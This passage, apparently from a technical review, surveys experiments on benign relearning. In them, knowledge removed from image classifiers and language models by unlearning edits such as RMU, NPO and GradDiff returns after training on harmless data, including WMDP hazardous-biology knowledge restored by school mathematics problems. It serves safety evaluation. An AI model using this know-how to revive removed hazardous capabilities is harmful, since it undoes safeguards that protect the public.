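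*Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) suggests that training a network on an unrelated task tends, at first, to restore some of what it has forgotten. The paper treats the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Forgetting moves the point away from its original position, and training on a new task moves it towards a third position. In a space with many dimensions, the path to the third position almost always starts by bringing the point slightly closer to the original one. In the paper's experiments, one epoch on an unrelated task improved performance on the old task in 63.4% of runs when other training had caused the forgetting, and in 65.3% when random noise had. In the first group, the share of runs with improved performance fell below half after the fifth epoch.

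The other explanation is directed reversal. A network may use the same features for the target clause and for other clauses, so an edit against the target also disturbs the other clauses. Suppose an edit weakens neuron 6 in the example above to suppress the clause for variables 3 and 11, which also weakens the clause for variables 9 and 13. If later training on variables 9 and 13 strengthens neuron 6 again, it strengthens both clauses. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes a similar effect in simpler networks, where relearning some forgotten associations moves all the weights closer to their earlier values.

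To choose between the two, Kodama and colleagues measured the direction in which the weights moved. For each neuron and clause, they took the change in the clause's weights during erasure and the change during later training, and calculated:

parallel fraction = length of the part of the later change that lies along the line of the erasure ÷ length of the whole later change

Suppose erasure lowers one weight by 10 and leaves a second unchanged, and later training raises the first by 3 and the second by 4. By Pythagoras, the later change has length 5. Its component along the line of the erasure has length 3, so the parallel fraction is 3/5, or 0.6. The fraction would be 1 if training had changed only the first weight, and 0 if it had changed only the second.

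If the weights drifted by chance, most of their movement should be sideways. The clauses had four to eight variables, and random directions among that many weights have an average parallel fraction of only about 0.3 to 0.4. For networks edited with task vectors, Kodama and colleagues found averages between 0.91 and 1.00 across all types of neuron, clause and later training. They conclude that random-like drift alone does not explain the recovery well and favour directed reversal.

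### Weaknesses in the case for reversal

The parallel fraction shows how closely the weights' movement followed the line of the erasure, but not whether they moved back. In the example, lowering the first weight by another 5 would also give a fraction of 1, although it would take the network further from its original state. The clause's return suggests that the weights did move back, at least in the networks where it returned.

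But the fraction must also have been high in many networks that did not recover the clause. After gradient ascent and training on non-target clauses, it averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for the target clause, yet that clause returned in fewer than half of the cases without shared variables.

This may have a simple explanation. In any training example, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input variable. An example that satisfies a clause makes all its variables true, so all the weights for that clause on a given neuron receive the same gradient. Erasure should therefore change those weights by similar amounts. Later training on other clauses should too, because the target variables appear in its examples more or less at random. If the weights change by nearly equal amounts each time, the two changes are nearly parallel whatever their signs, and the fraction will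 be close to 1 whether or not the later training reverses the erasure. Kodama and colleagues do not test this. Reporting the sign of the movement and its size relative to the erasure would help settle the question.

After task-vector erasure and training on non-target clauses, the weights for target clauses moved by an average of 0.18 to 0.19, and those for control clauses, which nobody had tried to erase, moved by 0.16 to 0.17. Kodama and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the clause types, so the later training did not act on the target clause in particular. This is compatible with reversal, since a repair that returned the whole network to its earlier state would also restore the target. It is also compatible with a general change in the weights that has little to do with the erasure.

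The non-target examples also overlapped with the target. Each example included extra true variables as noise, and these could include some, but never all, of the target clause's variables. Without this overlap, the first-layer weights for the target could not have changed, because a weight's gradient is zero when its input is zero. The overlap makes the experiment a better model of a real repair, in which harmless virology text uses many of the same terms as hazardous text, but the results may therefore not apply to training on material that shares nothing with the target.

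The analysis covers gradient ascent and task vectors but not distillation, where a new network has no earlier position to return to. It also leaves out the second-layer weights, although a change there could strengthen every clause that uses a given neuron. The results for gradient ascent, with averages from 0.71 to 1.00, are less uniform than those for task vectors.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that knowledge can survive an edit and return without being taught again, but much weaker evidence that it returns by directed reversal.

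### Larger networks and other kinds of forgetting

Kodama and colleagues leave larger models for future work. Their networks have two layers and a few clauses, while a language model has many layers and no list of its knowledge.

*Free-Lunch Learning* proves that relearning some forgotten associations becomes more likely to restore others as the number of weights grows, so small networks do not necessarily exaggerate the effect. However, the effect depends on the type of forgetting. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) studies networks whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. In these networks, relearning half of the associations tends to improve the other half if random noise caused the forgetting, but tends to make it worse if the weights shrank towards zero. Shared weights therefore do not guarantee that a repair restores removed knowledge.

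Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also retain knowledge after they stop using it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then on text that followed only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output, but they could still interpret text that used them, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay. Further training on other material can therefore eventually remove hidden knowledge, but this may take far longer than a typical repair.

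Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found another way knowledge can return. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, they taught a small network two sets of facts, each with answers from a different half of its vocabulary. They then trained it only on new facts with answers from one half. This shifted all the network's representations in a common direction that favoured the new answers, and recall of the old facts with answers from the other half collapsed. As the network learned the new facts individually, the common shift began to interfere, and training removed it. Recall of those old facts partly returned without further training on them, then slowly declined.

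The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, when Palit and colleagues taught it facts about invented people. But when they taught it the manufacturers of real products, the old facts did not return. They think this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common push stays useful. If so, whether hidden knowledge comes back could depend on the repair data. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and it had forgotten the facts as a side effect of ordinary training, not through a safety edit.

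In language models, too, the distance an edit moves the weights is a poor predictor of how much knowledge returns. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models that had been edited with existing methods and then trained on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set material. Distance was almost uncorrelated with the amount of knowledge recovered (−0.10). A score for how far the edit targeted weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set had a much stronger correlation (−0.74), and higher scores went with less recovery. Chen and colleagues argue that training on retained material can hardly change weights that the material doesn't use, so an edit to those weights should survive. This supports the part of the reversal hypothesis that concerns shared weights, although the later training also included the removed material.

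*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory of benign relearning that also depends on such connections. In this theory, training on related text can strengthen hidden knowledge if the two are closely coupled in the model. The theory applies to gradient ascent and NPO but not to RMU, which scrambles representations. Kodama and colleagues did not test RMU either.

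## Controlled experiments in which the removed material is harmless

In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, a forgotten clause often returned after training on other clauses. Other researchers have run similar tests on image classifiers and language models. They make a model forget certain photographs or facts, train it further on the retain set alone, and check whether the forgotten material comes back. Most repairs also train on the retain set, so these are the most direct tests of whether a repair can undo a safety edit.

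### Image classifiers trained again on the retain set

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget individual photographs. They chose images because the goal of unlearning is hard to define for a language model, since nobody can list every piece of training text that contributed to its knowledge of bioweapons. For an image classifier, the forget set is a list of particular pictures. The networks also had only about 11 million weights, so training a true reference model was practical.

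Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures, and the retain set was everything else.

In choosing those 500, Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on atypical pictures, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A network can recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that picture, so the reference model gets nearly all typical pictures right, and they can't be used to measure forgetting. Pictures chosen at random have the same problem, because most of them are typical.

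Several edits lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, close to the reference model's level, so they seemed to have worked. But when Siddiqui and colleagues trained the edited networks on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. The reference model stayed at about 50% after the same further training.

Networks edited in three quite different ways recovered almost all of the removed knowledge. SCRUB pushes the network's output probabilities for the forget set away from the original ones. Random relabelling trains the network on random labels for the same pictures. Circuit Breakers changes the network's representations, as RMU does in language models, so the image experiments cover a kind of edit that the small-network experiments did not.

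A common test of deletion did not reveal any problem with SCRUB. The test uses a network's behaviour to predict whether a picture was in its training data, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained reference model, so by this measure SCRUB left no more trace of the pictures than retraining did.

The pattern held when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes, and also on a collection with 100 classes. It was weaker on Imagenette, a collection of larger pictures. SCRUB had lowered accuracy on the forget set only to 85.7%. Training on the retain set raised it to 93.4%, while the reference model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%.

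### What the reference model rules out

Ordinary generalisation could also raise accuracy. A network trained on thousands of images of aeroplanes may get better at recognising aeroplanes in general, including unusual ones it has never seen. It could then do well on the forget set without having retained any information from it.

The reference model was trained on every picture in the retain set, so it should have the general skill that can be learned from it, yet it gets only about half of the forget set right. More training on the same pictures doesn't help. If an edit had removed every trace of the 500 pictures, training the edited network on the retain set should leave it at about 50% too. The networks that reached nearly 100% must therefore have kept information about the forget set in their weights.

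The same reasoning applies to a hazard test. As an invented example, suppose a reference model trained without hazardous biology scores 40% on WMDP and an edited model scores 30%. If a repair raises the edited model's score to 40%, it may have restored only general biology. If the score reaches 60%, the extra 20 points probably come from hazardous knowledge that the edit left behind. Without the reference model, researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain general biology could explain.

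The image experiments differ from a real repair in two ways that probably make the return look stronger. First, a network learns atypical pictures more or less one by one, while a language model learns the same fact from many texts and connects it with other facts. It is unclear how well results about single pictures carry over to such knowledge. Second, the retain set contained all the original training data except the forget set, whereas developers repair a language model with a small sample or with new text. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the networks had never seen, accuracy on the forget set recovered somewhat less.

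### Distance, connectivity and a defence

Some edits held up better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. They measured two properties.

The first is the distance between the original and the edited network. To calculate it, take the change in each weight, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

distance = √(sum of (edited weight − original weight)²)

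SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a short distance. In general, the further an edit had moved the weights, the less knowledge of the forgotten pictures returned.

The second property is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks that lie on a straight line between the original and the edited one:

weights at point *t* = (1 − *t*) × original weights + *t* × edited weights

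The interpolated network is the original at *t* = 0 and the edited one at *t* = 1, and at *t* = 0.5 every weight is halfway between. Two networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all along the line between them, and there is a barrier if accuracy collapses somewhere along it. There was a barrier between the original and the reference model, even though both had started from the same random weights, but none between the original and the SCRUB-edited network. Roughly speaking, an edited network is easy to turn back into the original when no barrier separates them.

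Siddiqui and colleagues developed three edits around these properties. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. CBFT is designed to create a barrier by making the network at the halfway point perform badly. The first two resisted the return of the forget set much better than earlier methods. CBFT did create a barrier, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and was less effective on CIFAR-10, so distance seems to predict resistance better than a barrier does.

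The protection was incomplete, since training on the retain set after Weight Distortion still raised accuracy on the forget set from 45.8% to 58.6%. If the original network classified all of those pictures correctly, which is likely since it had trained on them, this training restored about 24% of the lost accuracy (12.8 of 54.2 percentage points). The repaired network was also less accurate on new pictures, scoring 89.6% compared with 93.8% for a network that an ineffective edit had left almost unchanged. In general, the networks whose edits best resisted recovery had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The resistance disappeared when Siddiqui and colleagues applied Weight Dist Reg to a network about twice as large without adjusting the method's settings.

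This defence is also unlikely to suit language models. Weight Distortion disturbs the whole network, then relies on training with the retain set to repair it. This takes little compute for an image classifier, since a single pass through the retain set gave most of the benefit. But a language model is often trained on most of its text only once, so a single pass through a complete retain set would take about as much compute as training from scratch. Distance may also matter less in language models, where Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between distance and recovery, although their later training included some of the removed material.

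If the pictures return because of chance drift, rounding the weights to fewer digits might also bring them back. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on the forget set did not change until the rounding was so coarse that the network stopped working. This slightly favours directed reversal, in which training on shared features undoes the edit, over chance drift. The evidence is weak because rounding may move the weights less than training does.

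### Real facts in three language models

Peleg and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using facts that the models had learned in their original training. The forget set covers four public topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. It has 25 facts on each topic, 100 in total, so one percentage point in the results is one fact.

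The researchers ask about each fact in three ways, with at least 15 wordings of each question, and count the fact as forgotten only if the model answers none of them correctly, as judged by another language model. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question describes the topic instead of naming it, for example as the disaster of January 1986. By this rule, the three original models knew between 88% and 95% of the facts.

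The retain set contains questions about related subjects, such as other space missions, and about general knowledge. Peleg and colleagues made each model forget all four topics at once, then trained it further on the retain set they had used during the edit. The table shows the share of forget-set facts that each model knew before and after this further training.

| Edit | Llama-3.2-3B (originally 95%) | Ministral-3-3B (originally 88%) | Qwen3.5-9B (originally 89%) |
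|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 38% → 62% | 36% → 53% | 53% → 57% |
| NPO | 35% → 51% | 62% → 54% | 43% → 39% |
| PDU | 62% → 66% | 64% → 71% | 38% → 62% |
| JensUn | 8% → 18% | 20% → 45% | 4% → 20% |
| JensUn++ | 8% → 11% | 0% → 23% | 10% → 12% |

PDU suppresses answers, as GradDiff and NPO do. JensUn, from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forget set. Peleg and colleagues developed it into JensUn++, which trains the model to give a fluent refusal and to switch to that refusal when it has already begun to give the right answer.

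For GradDiff on Llama, the edit removed 57 points (from 95 to 38) and the later training restored 24 (from 38 to 62), so the recovered share is 24 ÷ 57, or about 42%. On the same model, the share is about 27% for NPO and 3% for JensUn++. The median across all 15 combinations of model and edit is 19%. The later training increased the number of known facts in 13 of the 15, so some recovery is normal, but it is much smaller than the near-complete recovery in the image classifiers.

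NPO is the exception, with falls of eight points on Ministral and four on Qwen. A change of four facts in a hundred could easily be chance. The larger fall may have something to do with answer length, because training on the retain set teaches the model to give short answers, which are less likely to include the right fact in passing. Peleg and colleagues do not investigate this.

JensUn++ gave the lowest final score on every model, but it is also the clearest case in which a developer who tested only before the repair would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. On Ministral, the edited model revealed none of the 100 facts under any wording, but after training on harmless questions it revealed 23. The score rose from 0% to 21% on direct and indirect questions, but only to 2% on reverse questions.

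A low score after JensUn++ may also mean that the model still refuses to answer, rather than that it lacks the knowledge. A smaller experiment on the Challenger topic supports this reading. Peleg and colleagues compared two versions of JensUn++ that differed only in whether the refusal began with the word "Unfortunately". After further training, the model scored 16% on the facts with the word and 48% without it. One word in a refusal seems unlikely to determine whether the weights still hold the facts, but it could easily affect how firmly the model has learned to refuse.

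### What the language-model results leave open

Unlike the image study, this experiment has no reference model, so Peleg and colleagues can't show that the returning answers came from knowledge left in the weights.

The strict rule makes this gap more serious because at least 45 wordings for each fact give a model many chances to guess correctly. A model that the edit has reduced to gibberish can't make sensible guesses, so repair could raise its score just by making it able to answer questions again. Reverse questions are especially easy to guess because the answer is always the topic. A model that starts to name the Challenger whenever someone asks about a shuttle accident will seem to have recovered many facts at once.

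Direct and indirect questions are less open to this problem. On these alone, the GradDiff version of Llama rose from 17% to 28%, against 74% for the original model. Counting only these questions lowers the recovered share from 42% to 19%. Some facts appear to return, but the headline figure probably overstates how many.

The later training also did more than restore lost ability. The original Llama model could answer only 43.6% of the retain-set training questions, while the edited models could answer at least 97% of them after this training. A developer who only wanted to repair the model would have stopped much earlier, but a developer might well add new knowledge in the same training run and so face this situation.

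Peleg and colleagues also removed the four topics from Llama one after another, so the earlier edits were followed by further training on other topics. With JensUn++, the model still recalled none of the facts from the first three topics after the fourth edit. This is encouraging, but each later edit also trained the model further to refuse, which an ordinary repair would not do.

### Facts that say nothing about one another

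An earlier experiment can partly substitute for a reference model. Deeb and Roger chose facts that give a model almost no help in working out the others, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They trained a model to forget all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could answer the test questions, it must have known the answers already, because the retraining could not have taught them.

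They compared the edited model with the original after both had received the same further training:

recovery rate = edited model's accuracy on the test facts ÷ original model's accuracy on the test facts

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method Deeb and Roger tried, including RMU and GradDiff. They concluded that the edits had hidden most of the information rather than removed it. Stronger edits did not solve the problem. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set, which tests knowledge the edit was meant to preserve, fell to 25% (chance on a four-option test), the model could still answer many of the questions about years after further training.

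The researchers checked the method in two ways. First, they invented people with random years of birth and trained a model that had never seen them on some of those years. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, only a little above guessing, so training on some of the facts barely helps a model guess the others. Second, they built a model with hidden knowledge by teaching it invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then training only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and further training quickly brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore detect hidden knowledge when it is known to be there.

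The results for invented birthdays were different when the model had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and a method that teaches wrong answers had rates below 35%. These rates include correct guesses. If the original model got nearly every birthday right, a model that had never learned any of them would have a rate of around 30%, so the two methods may have removed these facts almost completely. Ataee and Triantafillou saw a similar difference between recently learned text and older knowledge, so experiments with invented facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

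This design does not test a repair, however, because the further training used part of the forget set, which a developer would normally avoid. Those facts also concerned the same kind of subject as the test facts, and the questions had the same format. The experiment shows that hidden knowledge can return without new information, but not which of these similarities brought it back.

### Which harmless data restores knowledge

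Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that removed knowledge returns more because the repair text shares sentence forms with the forget set than because it shares a topic. If topic were the main cause, a developer could make a repair safer by leaving out text close in topic to the forget set, although this would repair less of the adjacent knowledge.

They used TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a language model that had learned the whole set, and made it forget ten of the authors. The test was whether the model could give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions:

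- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or which awards they had won.
- **Same form:** questions that asked for a full name in the same way, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

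Identical sentences score 1. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.4513 for the same-form set and 0.2349 for the same-topic set.

Under all three edits that Yoon and colleagues tried (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), training on the same-form questions restored more names than training on the same-topic questions. At one stage of the gradient ascent edit, the same-topic questions restored no names even after long training, while the same-form questions needed only a few steps. With SCRUB, the same-form questions restored the names completely.

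This study does have a reference model, which learned about the other 190 authors but never about the ten. It is a useful check because many questions in the same-topic set contain the author's full name, such as one asking where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. If training on these questions were enough to teach a model the answers, the reference model should have learned some of them too, but it gave none of the names at any point, whichever set it was trained on. The names that returned in the edited models must therefore have come from what the edits left behind.

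Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating each answer into a template and a keyword. In an answer such as "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", the first five words are the template, which recurs in many answers, and the name is the keyword. They compared the prediction loss on the two parts during the edit:

loss ratio = average loss on template words ÷ average loss on keywords

The ratio rose steadily as the edit went on, so the edit was suppressing the standard phrasing more than the names. A model that can't begin the sentence never gets to the name, so it passes the test. Training on the same phrasing with other names lets the model begin the sentence again, and it then produces the old name.

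The two sets also differ in what they ask for. The same-form questions ask for the same kind of fact, a person's name, so the model may have recovered a general willingness to name authors. Separating the two explanations would require questions that ask for names in very different words, or that use the same wording to ask for something else.

Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues fits their explanation less well than they suggest. They made a language model forget the Harry Potter books and then trained it on text about Harry Potter, on text about wizards and magic in general, or on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler. Earlier work had found that text closer to the topic restored more. Yoon and colleagues used the same amount of training for each text and recorded the best score along the way, and the filler did about as well as the other two. They point out that all three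 texts scored similarly for sentence form, between 0.18 and 0.19. But filler text has almost no sentence form in common with questions about a novel, so these low scores may reflect little more than the letters that any two texts share. Their measure of recovery also counted words in common with the original model's answers, so a model that went from gibberish to fluent English would score higher even if it had recovered no knowledge of the books.

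The filler result is good evidence that unrelated text can be risky too, but weak evidence that sentence form is the cause. Forgotten pictures also returned in the image experiments, which involved no sentences, so recovery doesn't seem to require sentence form. In those experiments, training on pictures the network had already learned helped recovery most. Shared form is probably one of several things that can help a model recover what it has forgotten.

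Yoon and colleagues accounted for form in the edit itself by first rewording the questions in the forget set in many different ways, which lowered their average similarity to the same-form questions from 0.4513 to 0.2241. The loss ratio then settled near 1, as expected if the edit suppresses names as much as phrasing. After a long enough edit, the same-form questions no longer restored any names. The edit also damaged other knowledge less, because the model forgot the names sooner and so needed less training. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after the usual edit.

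Varied wording does not protect every kind of edit. Peleg and colleagues also used many wordings for each fact, and they paired forget-set questions with retain-set questions of the same form so that the two could not be distinguished by phrasing. The pairing made the edits more thorough: on the Challenger topic, 4% of the facts remained in the GradDiff version of Llama with the pairing, compared with 40% without it. Yet in the experiment with all four topics, which used the same pairing, training on the retain set still raised the GradDiff figure from 38% to 62%. The many retain-set questions that copied the form of the forgotten ones may have helped the facts return, but Peleg and colleagues did not test this by retraining the models without those questions.

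## Experiments in which the removed knowledge is hazardous

Models sometimes recovered forgotten photographs and public events after training on other material, but developers of safety edits worry about hazardous knowledge, which a model absorbs from many scattered texts. Several researchers have therefore edited models to remove the biology or computer security knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark, trained them on harmless text and tested them again. The harmless text ranges from background reading on related subjects to school mathematics. The less related the text is to the removed material, the less likely the later training is to have taught the model the answers.

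### Background reading on related subjects

Hu, Fu and colleagues gave the first clear account of benign relearning on WMDP in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) credits them with discovering benign relearning and suggesting that unlearning may obscure knowledge instead of deleting it.

The experiments used two small open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, edited with several methods, including gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO. The edited models were then trained on general background about the subjects of the test questions, of the kind found in public medical articles. A filter removed passages that directly answered a test question.

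Hu and colleagues asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, grade each written answer from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent. It rose to 6.2 after the harmless training, close to the level before the edit.

They repeated the experiment on Zephyr with edits that needed less computation because they trained a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. The original model's average grade was 5.92. NPO lowered it to 1, and the later training raised it to 5.08, recovering about 83% of the loss. The recovered shares for gradient ascent and GradDiff were almost the same. Hu and colleagues found that edits of this kind were particularly easy to reverse.

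Grades may have risen partly because the repaired models wrote more fluently. The edited models often wrote broken text, and a fluent but wrong reply could still earn a middling grade.

The later training may also have taught the models something new. Hu and colleagues checked for this in their experiments on harmless material, such as the Harry Potter books. They gave the same later training to a model that had never learned the removed text, and it gained nothing. They report no such check for WMDP, where it would have been most useful because the background reading covered the subjects of the questions.

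A model edited with gradient ascent scored 24.7% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, about the level of guessing. Further training on background reading in English raised the score to 47.8%, and similar reading in German raised it to 43.8%. Training on gibberish left it at 25.1%. Not every kind of further training restores the knowledge, which counts against the idea that any small change to the weights is enough.

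The German result also bears on Yoon and colleagues' argument that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic. German text shares few phrases with English questions, yet it restored nearly as much as English text did. On the other hand, Yoon and colleagues found that text closely related to the WMDP questions loses most of its advantage over loosely related text when every text gets the same amount of training.

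Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for why related text works, based on a simple experiment with first names. They trained a language model on lists in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, made it forget the lists, and then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. This happened more often when the original lists had linked the two names more strongly. After the longest training, the pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

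Hazardous details might be similarly linked to the ordinary vocabulary of virology, so that training on the vocabulary also strengthens the details. This would be a form of the directed reversal that Kodama and colleagues proposed for their small networks. But a pair of names is much simpler than technical knowledge, and the model had learned the pair through recent fine-tuning.

### General web pages

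Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained edited models on a broad collection of web pages with no special connection to the removed knowledge. They tested RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a term that keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original.

The table shows the WMDP scores before the edit, after it, and after training on web pages. The Llama model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions.

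| Model and edit | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% → 14.6% → 65.7% | 42.0% → 10.6% → 41.1% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% → 18.5% → 66.2% | 42.0% → 14.3% → 41.8% |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0% → 10.8% → 72.0% | 46.6% → 6.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0% → 3.0% → 72.7% | 46.6% → 1.0% → 47.1% |

Every score returned to within two points of the original. But the scores after the edit were far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the edited models often chose none of the options. So some of the later rise must come from the models starting to answer again.

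Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions each model answered. For the LLMU version of Zephyr, it was 68.9% in biology, slightly above the original model's 66.5%. This edit seems mostly to have stopped the model from answering, although the questions it still answered may have been easier. The RMU version of Llama was right only 29.6% of the time when it answered, close to guessing. For that model, the later training restored correct answers as well as the tendency to answer.

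The RMU version of Zephyr is the clearest case, because it was the only model whose general abilities had not dropped noticeably, and its biology score still returned almost to its original level. General web pages contain some biology and computer security, and Doshi and Stickland don't report what the same training does to an unedited model. Even so, it is very unlikely that randomly selected web pages taught each model just enough to return it to its own original score.

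In separate edits, the researchers tried to remove all biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set, and tested the results on MMLU's biology and medicine questions. RMU lowered Llama's score from 69.6% to 13.6%, and training on web pages raised it to 69.5%. The same harmless training could therefore restore ordinary biology in one model and hazardous biology in another. There is no obvious reason it would restore only the ordinary biology in a model that had lost both.

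### School mathematics

In August 2026 a small independent project tested training text even further from biology. The researcher took six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each edited with a different method to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and trained them on a public set of school mathematics problems. The unedited model had scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Edit | Hazardous biology | Recovered share | MMLU |
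|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

ILU is added to other edits and is meant to make them survive later training. IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know when asked about the forget set, and to answer other questions normally.

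The most striking result came from RMU, where training on mathematics problems restored about 92% of the score that the edit had removed, while the MMLU score fell by 3.3 points. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The lack of a reference model is therefore less serious here than in the experiments on harmless facts.

Still, the original model should get the same mathematics training for comparison, because practice at solving problems might raise any model's WMDP score just by making it better at reasoning through hard questions. The project describes such a control but does not give its scores.

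*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares original and edited models after training on the same kind of mathematics problems. It reports forget quality, which is one minus the accuracy on WMDP biology, averaged over three points during that training; the figures here are converted back to accuracy. The training did not raise the accuracy of the original models, with Zephyr going from 64% to 63% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 72% to 71%. The version of Zephyr edited with RMU rose from 32% to 59%.

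The subject of the later training made almost no difference either. Wang and colleagues also trained the RMU version of Zephyr on five other tasks, including sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising paraphrases. Its average hazard score was 58% or 59% after each. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only related text restores knowledge. Hu and colleagues' gibberish experiment may have produced a different result because it used gradient ascent, which may be harder to undo than RMU, or because the text only needs to make sense.

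IDK-AP appears to have had the smallest rise, at 5.2 points, but the model had also become worse at answering questions in general, and such a model will tend to do badly on hazardous ones too. Its MMLU score was 47.3% before the mathematics training and 41.1% after it, compared with 62.4% for the unedited model in Wang and colleagues' tests. The edit had also damaged the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The original model refused 98% of a standard set, while the IDK-AP version refused none, even before the mathematics training.

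The mathematics training did not restore IDK-AP's harmless abilities, so IDK-AP is not an example of a successful repair that left the hazardous knowledge out. Its hazard score after a successful repair is unknown.

The ranking of the other methods is also uncertain. In both the independent project and the experiments of Wang and colleagues, more of the removed knowledge returned with RMU than with NPO. However, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported the reverse on multiple-choice questions. RMU resisted recovery better than NPO after training on unrelated tasks, including mathematics.

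The disagreement is odd because the two papers come from the same research group. One possible reason is the length of the later training. Wang and colleagues trained until the model stopped improving at the new task, while Fan and colleagues trained for a fixed time. The strength of each edit may also matter. The same group published five of the six models in the independent project, but another organisation published the RMU version, so comparing it with the others involves different developers as well as different methods.

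### When a broken model starts to work again

The GradDiff version shows how a hazard score can rise without hazardous knowledge in particular returning. Before the mathematics training, it scored 26.4% on hazardous biology and 24.9% on MMLU, so it did little better than guess on questions of any kind. Afterwards it scored 54.1% and 54.7%, which are similar rises of 27.7 and 29.8 points. The simplest explanation is that a broken model had begun to work again, as the collapsed version of Zephyr did when Ataee and Triantafillou retrained it.

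Broken models are easy to mistake for successful edits, because an ideal edit also lowers the WMDP score to about 25%. In the comparison in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.6% to between 24% and 25%, but they also lowered the MMLU score from 57.7% to between 23% and 27%. As with the collapsed versions of Zephyr, the gradient ascent and GradDiff versions had identical scores. Most of these methods were run with default settings, and other researchers have used them with much less damage to the model.

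The RMU result in the mathematics project is stronger evidence because the model's hazard score rose by 41.4 points while its score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell. The model scored 62.5% on MMLU before the mathematics training, so it could already answer multiple-choice questions when it had the knowledge. If the training had only repaired that skill, the MMLU score should have risen too.

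The control on the original model cannot by itself distinguish the return of hazardous knowledge from a general repair. The original model works properly, so the control shows how mathematics affects a working model, not a broken one. A researcher also needs to measure the edited model's general ability.

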